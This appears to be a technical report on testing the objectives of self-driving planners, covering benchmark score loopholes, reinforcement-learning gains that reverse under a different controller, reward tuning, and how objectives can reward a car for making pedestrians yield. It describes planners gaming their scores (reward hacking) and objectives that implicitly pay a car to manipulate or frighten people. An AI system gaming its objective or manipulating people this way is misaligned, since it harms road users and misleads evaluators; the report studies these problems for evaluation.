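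*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) explains that designers make sure a reward works in the scenes they have in mind, so it can fail in scenes they didn't consider. The paper therefore treats a reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the intended scenes, and has the agent act cautiously in others. An evaluator can apply this by asking the designers which scenes they had in mind, then testing outside them.

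### Tracing how a plan becomes a number

A scoring program simulates the car carrying out the plan, measures the motion, converts the measurements into subscores and combines them. A difference that matters to people can be lost at any of these stages. Zhu and colleagues, at Toyota and the University of North Texas, examined the stages for PDMS, the NAVSIM benchmark score.

The simplest gap between an objective and road users' interests is an outcome that the objective leaves out. In 42 pairs of right-way and wrong-way plans, the two kinds of plan scored almost the same because the formula gave direction of travel a weight of zero, even though the benchmark's software measured it. If direction had the same weight as progress, which is 5, the wrong-way plans would have scored 0.278 lower on average. If driving the wrong way cancelled the rest of the score, as hitting a cyclist does, the difference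 would have been 0.797.

Thresholds hide differences even in outcomes that the score measures. PDMS gives full marks for comfort to any motion within its limits, and the plans in one comparison used only about a third of what the limits allow. A planner called DiffusionDriveV2 generated 800 candidate plans for each of 450 difficult scenes. In 274 of those scenes, multiple plans tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of 147 plans in each tie. The tied plans' peak sideways acceleration ranged from about 1 to 6 m/s², roughly the difference between a gentle bend and a hard swerve, but the score did not favour the gentler plans.

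The simulation can also remove differences between plans before they are scored. In NAVSIM, a controller steers a simulated car along the plan, smoothing out abrupt changes, and PDMS scores the car's motion. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in the plans of the planner ReCogDrive-2B rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

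Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by smoothing the zigzags out of DiffusionDriveV2's planned paths. The smoothing removed at least 70% of the variation in heading but changed the mean score by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly wavering plan scored 0.979, while the recorded human driver scored 0.878.

A controller is meant to smooth out a jagged plan, and passengers feel the car's motion, not the plan. The difference between the two becomes dangerous if training produces plans that work only with that controller.

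### Optimising harder while watching other measures

A common form of *Goodhart's law* states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. PDMS is an example. It has no term for driving direction, but it can still rank planners that imitate human drivers reasonably well, because they rarely drive on the wrong side. Reinforcement learning produces plans that no human drove and keeps those that score highest, so good progress no longer reliably comes with correct direction.

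To detect such behaviour, the evaluator needs to track measures that are not in the objective as the optimisation gets stronger. Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows two planners trained on PDMS. The last two rows are results on the original scenes of a harder test. In that test, *extended comfort* measures whether the motion from one plan is consistent with the next, since a car that keeps changing its plan is unpleasant to ride in.

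| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B before | ReCogDrive-2B after | NoRD before | NoRD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Correct direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Variation in heading (radians, lower is better) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Extended comfort | 0.764 | 0.329 | 0.604 | 0.653 |
| Staying on the road | 0.827 | 0.907 | 0.651 | 0.836 |

ReCogDrive-2B became better at staying on the road, which PDMS rewards heavily, and worse on the three measures that PDMS leaves out. Its overall result on the harder test, which uses the extended score, fell from 0.278 to 0.270, but the difference was not statistically significant.

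NoRD improved on every measure in the table, so training on PDMS does not always make driving worse. Zhu and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither. NoRD started from a much lower score, which left more room for genuine improvement. It also chooses from a fixed list of trajectories taken from human driving, which may keep it from producing strange ones.

NoRD's result also shows why an evaluator should check what caused a score to rise. Its progress subscore rose by 0.091, although it planned slower and shorter drives than before. The subscore rose because the plans were safer. PDMS gives no credit for progress to a plan that leaves the road or causes a serious collision, and the share of plans that avoided both rose from 82% to 92%. Among those plans, progress was the same as before.

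These comparisons have only two points, before and after. A search at driving time can show what happens in between, because the evaluator can strengthen it one round at a time. Zhu and colleagues did this with Xu and colleagues' search for plans that a learned scorer rates highly. After one round, the top-rated plan's PDMS had risen by 0.008, while its direction score had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. Further rounds changed little. The plan that the method would drive kept more of its direction score, because the method penalises plans that stray far from the planner's own proposal. After ten rounds, that plan scored 0.931 for direction, against 0.906 for the top-rated plan.

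An evaluator can do the same during training by saving the policy at regular intervals and plotting the objective beside the outside measures. If the objective keeps rising while the outside measures fall, the later gains are suspect. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) describes a training schedule that uses PDMS as the planning reward only in the first phase, then replaces it with rewards for safety and for ending near a reference position.

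The outside measures stay informative only while nobody optimises them. Once a developer starts choosing between versions by their direction score, that score becomes part of the target, and the evaluator needs new measures.

The study did not ask passengers or pedestrians to judge the optimised driving. Driving against traffic is clearly bad, but the harm from a more jagged plan is an inference. The study also used released versions of each planner without retraining them, so it could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

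### Changing the simulation around the policy

Small errors that hardly affect a single plan can build up when a planner keeps replanning, as it does on the road. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran five planners in a closed-loop simulator, where each planner made a new plan every half second for four seconds. They chose 288 scenes because an earlier planner had failed in them.

They ran each planner in two ways. In one, the benchmark's controller steered the simulated car along the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. Both used the same scenes, scoring and first plan. The table shows how much optimisation changed each planner's PDMS.

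| Planner | Change with the controller | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| Xu and colleagues' search | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five, a large improvement with the controller became a large loss with playback. After reinforcement learning, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

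An earlier playback run of Qwen-Drive suggests how this happened. In 83% of its plans, the car would slow down between half a second and one second ahead. But the simulator carried out only the first half second of each plan, and the next plan set a speed that was on average 2.2 m/s higher than the previous plan had set for the same moment. In one scene, successive plans kept postponing the slowdown, and the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s and left the road.

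The reversal shows that the benefit of training depended on both the planner and the controller, so a manufacturer that uses the same planner with a different controller has no evidence that the benefit will remain. It does not show that the planners would crash in a real car. Playback is also unrealistic, since no car follows a plan exactly and other traffic in this comparison did not react.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with another planner, using recordings from 13.2 km of city driving. The team is largely the same, so this is not an independent check. Training the planner on a score for complete four-second plans raised its open-loop score from 0.784 to 0.809. In closed-loop simulation, its success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1%, and its rate of at-fault collisions rose from 7.8% to 12.2%. The test had only 90 short events, so the drop in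 success rate amounts to about six events. Half of the 90 were chosen because the original planner had failed in open loop.

The researchers traced the problem to the start of each plan, which was about 0.7 m/s too fast. When they made the start of recorded human drives 1 m/s faster and left the rest unchanged, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. A car that replans every half second drives only the start of each plan, so it repeats the error each time. This can't fully explain the extra collisions, because the planner was already 0.64 m/s too fast before this stage of training.

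Their remedy is better evidence for the diagnosis. They kept the scoring formula but used it to score the drive that results when the planner carries out the start of each plan and then replans. Success rose to 94.4%, and to 95.2% when they also rewarded the planner for starting each plan with a speed change typical of human drivers. Choosing which motion to score mattered more than choosing the terms in the formula.

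Open-loop gains sometimes carry over to closed-loop driving. When the same team repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, training on the score for complete plans raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%. But the team also cites *NavSafe-∞*, a 2026 benchmark by Bao and colleagues, as showing that open-loop gains do not reliably make closed-loop driving safer, and that training on open-loop scores can give up safety margin for progress. An evaluator should therefore treat an open-loop gain as a reason to run closed-loop tests, with more than one controller and with traffic that reacts.

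### Closing two gaps in the Rater Feedback Score

Scores based on human ratings also have loopholes. Before using Waymo's Rater Feedback Score for training, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) identified two gaps in it in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. The score checks a plan only at three and five seconds, so a car could swerve towards the kerb at four seconds without losing points. It also counts only the best match among the three rated paths, so a policy can learn to copy whichever highly rated path is easiest to match in the training scenes.

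For training, they checked the plan at every second from one to five. They also replaced the best match with a weighted sum over all three paths, in which a path rated y has a weight proportional to e^(0.3y). If raters gave the three paths 10, 6 and 4, the weights would be 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. A plan that matches only one path earns that path's rating times its weight, which is 6.8 for the best path and 1.2 for the second. The original score would give 10 and 6.

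The new formula also has a flaw. Where the tolerance zones of the best and worst paths overlap, a plan inside both earns 6.8 + 0.11 × 4 = 7.24, more than a plan that matches only the best path. So the car gains a little by staying close to a path that raters disliked. This may rarely matter, but it shows why a repaired objective needs to be tested again from the beginning.

Lu and colleagues used the original score to judge the trained planners on 100 driving sequences kept out of this training. The planner scored 7.990 when trained on the original score and 8.211 when trained with both changes. Almost all of the gain seems to come from the weighted sum, because checking more moments without it gave 7.965. That is unsurprising, since the original score checks only two moments and can't detect better driving between them. The researchers also picked the best version from each training run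 by its score on the same 100 sequences, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

They inferred the two gaps from the formula and did not show a planner exploiting them. In one comparison run, the score kept rising on the training sequences but fell on the others, which they describe as a signature of reward hacking. A planner that had memorised the 338 training sequences would produce the same pattern. To distinguish reward hacking from memorisation, an evaluator would have to check the plans for harmful behaviour at the moments the score does not cover.

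### What a longer score fixes

Adding a missing outcome to the score does help with that outcome. When Zhu and colleagues ran the search method with a scorer built for EPDMS, the extended score that includes the direction of travel, the average direction score rose very slightly instead of falling. Doubtful gains are also smaller under EPDMS. ReCogDrive-2B's improvement falls from 0.042 under PDMS to 0.019, and DiffusionDriveV2's advantage over its predecessor falls from 0.029 to 0.003, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

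But EPDMS leaves other problems almost unchanged. Plans still tied for the top score in 269 of the 450 difficult scenes, compared with 274 under PDMS. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail comfort test with three gradual ones, DiffusionDriveV2 kept between 65% and 98% of its advantage, because the new tests still measured motion after the controller had smoothed it.

The follow-up by Zhu and colleagues added further terms to the score for stop signs, yielding at crosswalks and obeying people who direct traffic. Training on it still led to more collisions in closed loop until the researchers changed which motion it scored. The extra terms couldn't fix the problem because the fault was in the simulation, which runs before the score is applied.

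*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) argues that compressing driving's many goals into one number biases the optimisation, so that offline scores and safety in operation diverge. Adding terms to the formula doesn't avoid this, because the result is still one number. The evaluator should keep the separate measurements, and repeat the edits, the stronger optimisation and the change of controller whenever the formula changes.

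### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually respond to bad behaviour by adjusting the reward and training again. All eight author teams who replied to Knox and colleagues had done this, as had 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023).

The method catches obvious loopholes. Knox and colleagues saw no obviously catastrophic ones in the driving papers, and suspect that the designers had already noticed and patched them. Subtler loopholes can remain, partly because designers are likely to train the final policy for longer than the versions used for tuning. A loophole that takes a long time to learn would appear only after tuning ended.

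A tuned reward may also suit only the algorithm its designer happened to use. Booth and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent has to find food and water. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the time it spends without hunger. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then repeated the training with the discount factor lowered from 0.99 to 0.8, which gives later rewards less weight. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the first, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order.

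The researchers found similarly low correlations with 107 rewards that experts had written by hand, ranging from −0.08 to 0.25 across pairs of algorithms. One reward led to a true score of about 232,000 with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. These results are more worrying than the earlier ones, because most of the earlier rewards were arbitrary combinations of numbers.

The experts were 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly students, who each had an hour to design a reward for this task. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout of the grid. A common mistake was to rate how good each moment was and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to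 stand at the water and drink forever. The cars that Jaeger and colleagues saw waiting through green lights had been trained with the same kind of mistake, a reward for each moment at a red light.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts overfitted their rewards, meaning they had tried and rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test is loose because it ignores which algorithm the expert had chosen, and a one-hour exercise on a grid is very different from a driving project. Still, the result gives an evaluator good reason to train with a second algorithm before trusting a tuned reward.

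Knox and colleagues consider tuning legitimate in two situations. Designers may tune shaping rewards freely if they keep them separate from the true reward, because shaping rewards are part of the method for solving the problem, not part of the problem. Designers may also change the true reward when they learn something about which outcomes matter by watching the car, as long as they change it only to measure those outcomes better.

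Suppose a designer sees a car drift into the oncoming lane and discovers that the objective gives no weight to direction of travel. Adding a term for direction corrects that omission. If the designer instead raises the comfort weight, and keeps the change because the car happened to drift less in the next training run, the objective now trades safety against comfort at a different rate without anyone having decided that it should. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by asking for a log of every change and the reason for it, written before the next run. The final version then has to go through the pair and crash-rate tests again, since even a justified change can make a previously correct exchange rate wrong.

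## Testing whether the objective pays the car to impose on others

A car can make progress by getting other people to give way. If its objective counts progress but not other people's delay or fear, the car scores higher each time a pedestrian steps back onto the kerb or a driver brakes to let it in. This can happen even when the scoring software works as its designers intended, and better predictions of how people behave can make the problem worse.

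### How other people's reactions enter the plan

Many planners treat other road users as moving obstacles. They predict where a pedestrian will walk and plan around that path, assuming the car's actions won't change it. If they predict that the pedestrian will cross, the car brakes.

Other planners predict how people will react to each plan. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built an early one. They assumed that a human driver does whatever is best under the driver's own reward function, which they estimated from examples of human driving. The planner then chooses the car's actions u to maximise

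R(u, h(u))

where R is the car's reward and h(u) is the driver's predicted response to u. Since the response depends on u, the planner can choose an action for the response it will cause.

The researchers wrote no rules for signalling to people, but in simulation the car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows that this behaviour came from the car's expectation that drivers would react to it. The car merged behind a driver when it treated them as a moving obstacle, but ahead of them when it expected them to brake.

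The follow-up by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, makes clear that the researchers had asked for some of these effects. But the car also inched into a junction to test whether it could get through, which served its own progress. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that optimising the car's own reward can implicitly manipulate a human driver. In that scheme, each car accounts for its influence on only one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, so its plan ignores any braking it causes further back in the queue.

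The same ability can benefit traffic as a whole while still imposing on someone. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff such as 23 m/s (83 km/h), the car brakes to block the driver until they change lanes. The paper presents this as helping the driver into the widest gap, but the driver might see it as being forced to change lanes.

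A high collision penalty only partly protects other people. At the official US values discussed earlier, saving one passenger four seconds would justify adding at most a 1-in-565-million chance of a death. A planner using those values would wait if it calculated any real chance that a pedestrian would keep walking and the car could not stop. But if the planner predicts only that the pedestrian will give way, and treats that as certain, it calculates no added risk and drives on. In that case, the objective needs a separate term for what the pedestrian loses by giving way.

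### Measuring imposition against a reference car

A car's *imposition* on a person is the time, effort or risk the person bears around that car, minus what they would bear around a reference car that yields as law or custom expects. Effort includes having to brake hard or run.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, put a similar comparison into a planner's cost:

cost = own cost + λ × max(0, other driver's cost with this car − other driver's cost with the reference)

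The weight λ sets the importance of courtesy. Because of the max, the objective penalizes the car for leaving someone worse off than the reference would, but does not reward it for leaving them better off. If an evaluator applies the formula to each person separately, the car cannot offset a pedestrian's six-second delay by saving another driver six seconds.

In simulated lane changes, raising λ made the car leave a larger gap in front of a human driver, who then braked less. When the driver started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. At a junction, the selfish car turned left at once and forced an oncoming driver to brake, while the courteous car waited. These demonstrations used a few hand-built scenes and gave the car the simulated driver's exact cost function.

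The result can depend on the choice of reference. Sun and colleagues tried three: no car at all, a car that does everything it can to help, and a car that carries on as before. The table applies these and the lawful reference to a pedestrian who has priority at a crossing. Crossing takes 8 seconds, but the pedestrian needs 15 seconds in total if the tested car pushes through.

| Reference | Pedestrian's time with the reference | Imposition by the tested car |
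|---|---|---|
| No car on the road | 8 s | 7 s |
| A car that does everything it can to help | 8 s | 7 s |
| A car that keeps its speed | 15 s | 0 s |
| A car that yields as the law requires | 9 s | 6 s |

If the reference car keeps its speed, the tested car imposes nothing, because the pedestrian would have had to wait anyway. Sun and colleagues found the same reversal in a scene where a human driver was turning right and the automated car was coming from the left. The car yielded with the first two references and went first with the third, though each version counts as courteous under its own formula.

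The lawful reference has the advantage of depending on who has priority. If the car has a green light and the pedestrian does not, the reference car also drives on, so there is no imposition. But where drivers routinely ignore a crossing, a reference based on custom would not count it as an imposition when the car ignores it too. A customary reference can also drift, because a large fleet of cars that drive aggressively would change what people expect. The evaluator should fix the reference before seeing any results, and report results under both references where law and custom disagree.

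Courtesy to one person can also impose on another. In one of Sun and colleagues' scenes, a car with a high λ backed up to block the vehicle behind it so that an oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. Its objective included courtesy to the oncoming driver but gave no weight to the driver it blocked. An evaluator therefore has to calculate how much the car imposes on each person nearby.

### Setting a weight on other people's outcomes

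Psychologists use *social value orientation* to describe how somebody weighs their own rewards against another person's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle a:

utility = cos(a) × own reward + sin(a) × other's reward

At 0° the driver is egoistic and ignores the other person. At 45° the driver weighs both people equally, which the researchers call prosocial, and at 90° the driver considers only the other person. At −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other person's loss.

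Suppose that pushing through a crossing saves the passenger 4 seconds and costs a pedestrian 6. If yielding scores 0, pushing through scores 4cos(a) − 6sin(a):

| Angle | Score for pushing through | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | 7.07 | Push through |
| 0° | 4.00 | Push through |
| 30° | 0.46 | Push through |
| 45° | −1.41 | Yield |
| 90° | −6.00 | Yield |

The car pushes through when tan(a) is below 4/6, which means a is below about 34°. Between 0° and 90°, tan(a) is the weight given to a second of another person's time relative to a second of the passenger's, as λ is in the courtesy formula. PDMS has no term for other people's delay, so its angle for time is 0°.

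The angle does not account for who has priority. If the car carries three passengers who each save 4 seconds, and the objective adds up their time, the car goes first at any angle below about 63°. A car at 45° would then drive through a crossing where the law requires it to stop. The objective therefore needs a separate rule for priority, and the angle is most useful where the law does not specify who goes first.

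Schwarting and colleagues mainly used the angle to predict other drivers' movements. They tested this on 92 recorded motorway merges. Compared with a model that ignored interaction, assuming that every driver was egoistic reduced the position error by about 5%, and estimating each driver's angle from their movements reduced it by about 25%. This is good evidence that drivers differ in how much they give way and that a car can detect the difference.

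That ability can also be misused. In the researchers' example of a left turn across traffic, the car waits if the oncoming driver seems egoistic and turns if the driver seems prosocial. People cooperate this way too. But if the car's own angle is 0°, better estimates of other drivers will help it impose most on the most considerate people.

The researchers suggest that a user could set the car's own angle, or that the car could change it with the situation, for example by becoming more competitive when merging. An evaluator should ask for the full range of angles the software allows. A negative angle is hard to defend because it rewards delaying someone even when the passenger gains nothing. A user setting could also let occupants choose a driving style at other people's expense. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) found a willingness to accept risk for others,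 which suggests that many people would want an angle above 0°, though it does not identify the right one.

### Finding the incentive on paper

An evaluator can look for this problem before running a simulation by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has nodes for the car's decision, each thing that matters and the score, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proposed using such diagrams to find out what a system might have an incentive to observe or control.

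In a later paper, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an *instrumental control incentive*. A system has one on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of raising its score. They prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when the arrows lead from the decision, through the variable, to the score. For a car at a crossing, one path is:

car's motion → pedestrian gives way → car's progress → score

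The objective may therefore reward the car for making the pedestrian give way. The pedestrian's fear needs its own node. If the car's approach causes fear but the fear doesn't affect whether the pedestrian gives way, it is a side effect that the objective gives the car no incentive to cause or avoid. But if frightened people give way sooner, their fear helps the car make progress, and the objective may reward frightening them.

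Adding a term for the pedestrian's delay leaves this path in place and adds a second one, through the delay, that lowers the score. Which effect is larger depends on the weights. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is, so the evaluator still has to calculate the net effect.

Another option is to cut the path by which influencing the pedestrian raises the car's score. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and could gain clicks by changing users' opinions. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, so that changing those preferences does not increase its reward. A car's progress could similarly be scored as if the pedestrian had behaved as they would with the reference car. The car would then get no credit for progress it made by scaring the pedestrian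 back.

Collisions should still depend on what the real pedestrian does, so one path through the pedestrian's behaviour would remain. That path can be useful, since sounding the horn at someone who steps out without looking also influences them. The diagram shows where the car may gain from influencing people, and the evaluator has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Testing with people who react

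Tests that replay recorded traffic cannot reveal the incentive, because the recorded pedestrians do not react to the car. The replay therefore lacks the diagram's arrow from the car's motion to the pedestrian's behaviour. If the car follows a plan that would make a real pedestrian jump back, the recorded pedestrian stays on the same path, and the car either misses or hits them.

The evaluator therefore needs simulated people who react, and can start by testing the objective alone. The evaluator scores two scripted drives past the same simulated pedestrian, one in which the car yields and one in which it pushes through. Under the PDMS formula, pushing through with full progress scores 1, while yielding at half the possible progress scores 0.792. If the pedestrian reacts so late that the car loses its time-to-collision points, pushing through scores only 0.583. The formula thus discourages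 near misses but rewards the car for showing early enough that it won't yield, so that the pedestrian gives way in time.

The simulated people need to vary in patience. Some pedestrians should step back at the first sign of a car, some should insist on their priority, and a few should not notice the car at all. Distelzweig and colleagues created such variety among drivers by training a single network with changing reward weights, then fixing the weights to produce aggressive, normal and cautious traffic. An evaluator would need similar variety among pedestrians and cyclists to test whether the car imposes on them.

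Results from Distelzweig and colleagues show why a driving policy should not be tested only among copies of itself. They trained a policy in *self-play*, where every car in the simulation learns with the same policy, using a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. On difficult scenes, it scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, 46.7 among rule-based drivers and 38.8 among recorded traffic that could not react. It also caused the fewest collisions among its copies. The copies may have learned to make room for each other in ways that other drivers do not, but the researchers did not test this explanation. Their score also does not measure anyone else's delay.

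The next test is to remove the car's ability to predict reactions. The evaluator fixes each person's predicted path so that it no longer depends on the car's plan, and repeats the same encounters. Suppose 100 pedestrians with priority meet each version of the car:

| Result | Reference car | Tested car | Tested car, reactions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians who go first | 90 | 62 | 88 |
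| Pedestrians who stop with the car under 2 s away | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Pedestrians' average delay | 1.0 s | 3.4 s | 1.2 s |

Here the car was using its predictions to go first, and the 14 late stops suggest that it frightened some people. If another car loses its predictions, it might get stuck at junctions while its effect on pedestrians hardly changes. That car was probably using its predictions to coordinate, which is what most people would want. The evaluator should record who yields, how often and how late, and break down the results by how patient people are, since an average may not reveal that a car imposes only on timid people.

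Some driving policies are single neural networks with no separate prediction component to remove. For these, the evaluator can instead vary how pedestrians behave. If the car approaches faster once pedestrians show early signs of giving way, it has learned to respond to their willingness to yield. The evaluator could also train a second copy among people who never give way and compare the two, which would show how much of the behaviour depends on expecting others to yield.

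### How assertive a car should be

A car that always yields can also impose on others. Suppose pedestrians reach a crossing at random, one every two seconds on average, and the car needs eight clear seconds to pass. If nobody ever lets it through, it will wait about 99 seconds on average, and ten people queued behind it would lose more than 16 minutes between them. The reference car can serve as the baseline here too. If drivers are customarily expected to edge forward after a reasonable wait, a car that keeps waiting imposes on everyone behind it.

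Hesitation may also cause crashes. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving automated cars in California, in which human drivers had rear-ended the automated car in 57% of cases. They attribute many of these to unexpected behaviour by the car. The figure is several years old, and a rear-end crash does not prove that the front car was too cautious. In newer simulations by Distelzweig and colleagues, the cautious policy collided slightly more often than the normal one, but the aggressive policy collided most. This supports balanced driving more than assertive driving.

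The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) contains a stronger claim from Sadigh's research, that planning to influence people makes cars more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. The efficiency gain is plausible because the planner optimises for it. But a safety result from a simulation or a small user study does not show what would happen when thousands of cars rely on other people to brake.

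People who learn that a car will always stop can exploit it by stepping out or cutting in at no risk. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* treats this as a decision that weighs the time gained against the danger and the social consequences of breaking a rule. In its virtual-reality experiment, participants delivered pizza through city traffic under different degrees of urgency and social control. Exploitation is a reason for the car to go when it has priority, but not to take priority from someone else.

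In the best recent experiment on how drivers feel about these choices, Yang, Chang and colleagues (*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025) had 50 New York drivers meet an automated car at virtual junctions without traffic lights. One version of the car decided whether to yield using a model trained on encounters between human drivers. Another was meant always to yield, and a third never yielded. Drivers felt less stress and hesitated less with the first version, which responded to them, than with the other two.

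This is limited evidence against both extremes. The "always yield" car kept rolling slowly towards the junction and then drove through, so drivers may have disliked the ambiguity more than the yielding itself. The participants were also young (average age 27), and all were in cars, whereas a pedestrian might prefer a car that simply stops.

The effects on traffic as a whole are also mixed. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV) considering courtesy, ethics* compared five courtesy strategies and found that courteous vehicles could also benefit from their own courtesy, especially in heavy traffic. In moderate and heavy traffic, vehicles moved better and more fairly, but less safely, under the strategy labelled egoism than under the one labelled altruism at the same level of courtesy.

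In late 2025, a Waymo manager told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had made its cars more assertive because it needed this to operate at scale in busy San Francisco. To judge whether other road users lost by the change, an evaluator would run the old and new software through the same encounters and compare how much each version imposes on each group. An update that shortens the queue behind the car without delaying pedestrians more or causing more late stops has removed needless hesitation. If pedestrians wait longer than they would for the reference car, the car is saving its passengers time by making pedestrians wait.

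## Deciding on release and checking the objective against road evidence

No driving objective is likely to pass every test, so someone has to decide which flaws are tolerable before the car carries the public. Crashes, complaints and police citations later provide evidence about that decision. To use this evidence, an investigator needs a record of the objective in use at the time, because the company may have changed it several times since.

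### What the release file should contain

The file should begin with the complete objective, including every attribute, weight and threshold, the conditions that end a drive, the discount factor for later rewards and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues found all of this in only one of ten papers. They suspect, but did not test, that papers with missing details also tend to have worse rewards. They also recommend recording the reason for each choice, because writing it down may expose a mistake.

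The time step can change how much a future crash counts in an objective. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a crash ten seconds ahead counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its full penalty. With twenty steps a second, it counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Without the time step, someone who knows the penalty and the discount factor still cannot tell how strongly the objective discourages that crash.

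The file should also list the parts of the system that can override or distort the objective, such as reward clipping, learned scorers, braking caps and timers. It should identify which planner and controller versions the evaluator tested together, because a change that improves results with one controller can worsen them with another.

The file should report test results separately for each group. For cyclists, it would list the pairs of drives that the objective misranks, the crash risk the objective allows, how well it agrees with cyclists' own judgements, any loopholes that endanger them, and how much the car imposes on them. A single overall grade could hide bad results for cyclists behind good results for passengers.

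The company needs a separate list of the failures it has accepted. One entry might record that the objective scores passing a cyclist at 30 centimetres the same as passing at 1.5 metres, and that the head of safety accepted this on 3 March because a separate rule keeps the car 1.5 metres away. The acceptance would lapse if the car broke that rule more than once in 1,000 passes. Such an entry makes a named person responsible and fixes in advance what evidence would reverse the decision.

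If the objective misranks a pair that every group ranks the same way, the company should not release the car unless it can show that something outside the objective prevents the behaviour. For less clear failures, someone other than the objective's designer should sign the release decision. The file should also record what the people exposed to the risk said about it, since they will not be signing.

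### Who can inspect a secret or learned objective

Robotaxi companies generally do not publish their objectives, but a regulator can often demand documents that the public cannot see. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, defined "document" to include program libraries and the inputs and outputs of data processing. Waymo could claim confidentiality for trade secrets, but it then had to supply a full copy for the agency and a redacted one for the public. Failing to respond could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

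An outside auditor could test an objective without reading its code if the company ran a service that accepts recorded or invented drives and returns their scores. If the objective is a weighted sum of eight known attributes plus a constant, the auditor can calculate every weight from nine suitably varied drives. If the company objects that the weights are secret, the auditor could report only the test results.

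A learned model is harder to inspect because its exchange rates are not listed anywhere. If developers trained it to imitate people, the evaluator should ask whose driving it copied and how they filtered the recordings. If the developers then improved it with reinforcement learning, they still have the reward they used, though nobody can read it from the finished network. An auditor can query a learned scorer the same way as a formula, but the answers are reliable only for drives similar to those tested.

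Behaviour alone reveals much less. Suppose going first at a crossing saves time worth 0.01 points. A car with a collision penalty of 2,000 points waits whenever the chance of hitting someone is above 1 in 200,000, while a car with a penalty of 75,000 waits whenever it is above 1 in 7.5 million. The two cars behave differently only at crossings where the risk is between those figures, so an observer would need to estimate tiny risks accurately to tell them apart.

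Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that this problem is general, because many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Even a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, since every policy then scores the same. An outsider can still rule out some objectives. For example, if a car regularly takes a measurable risk to save two seconds, it is not competently maximising an objective that forbids that trade.

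### What authorities examine

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and lawfully. The principles must aim for safer roads overall and for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. It makes it an offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, but does not require a company to submit its objective.

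In January 2026, a UN working party agreed the text of the UN regulation on automated driving systems. The regulation relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, check its claims with track and road tests, and receive reports once the vehicle is in service. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles use a similar mixture of audits, documents and tests. Their ban on putting passengers ahead of people outside the car comes closest to regulating the objective, but the rules do not require a list of the planner's weights, which would show whether it complies.

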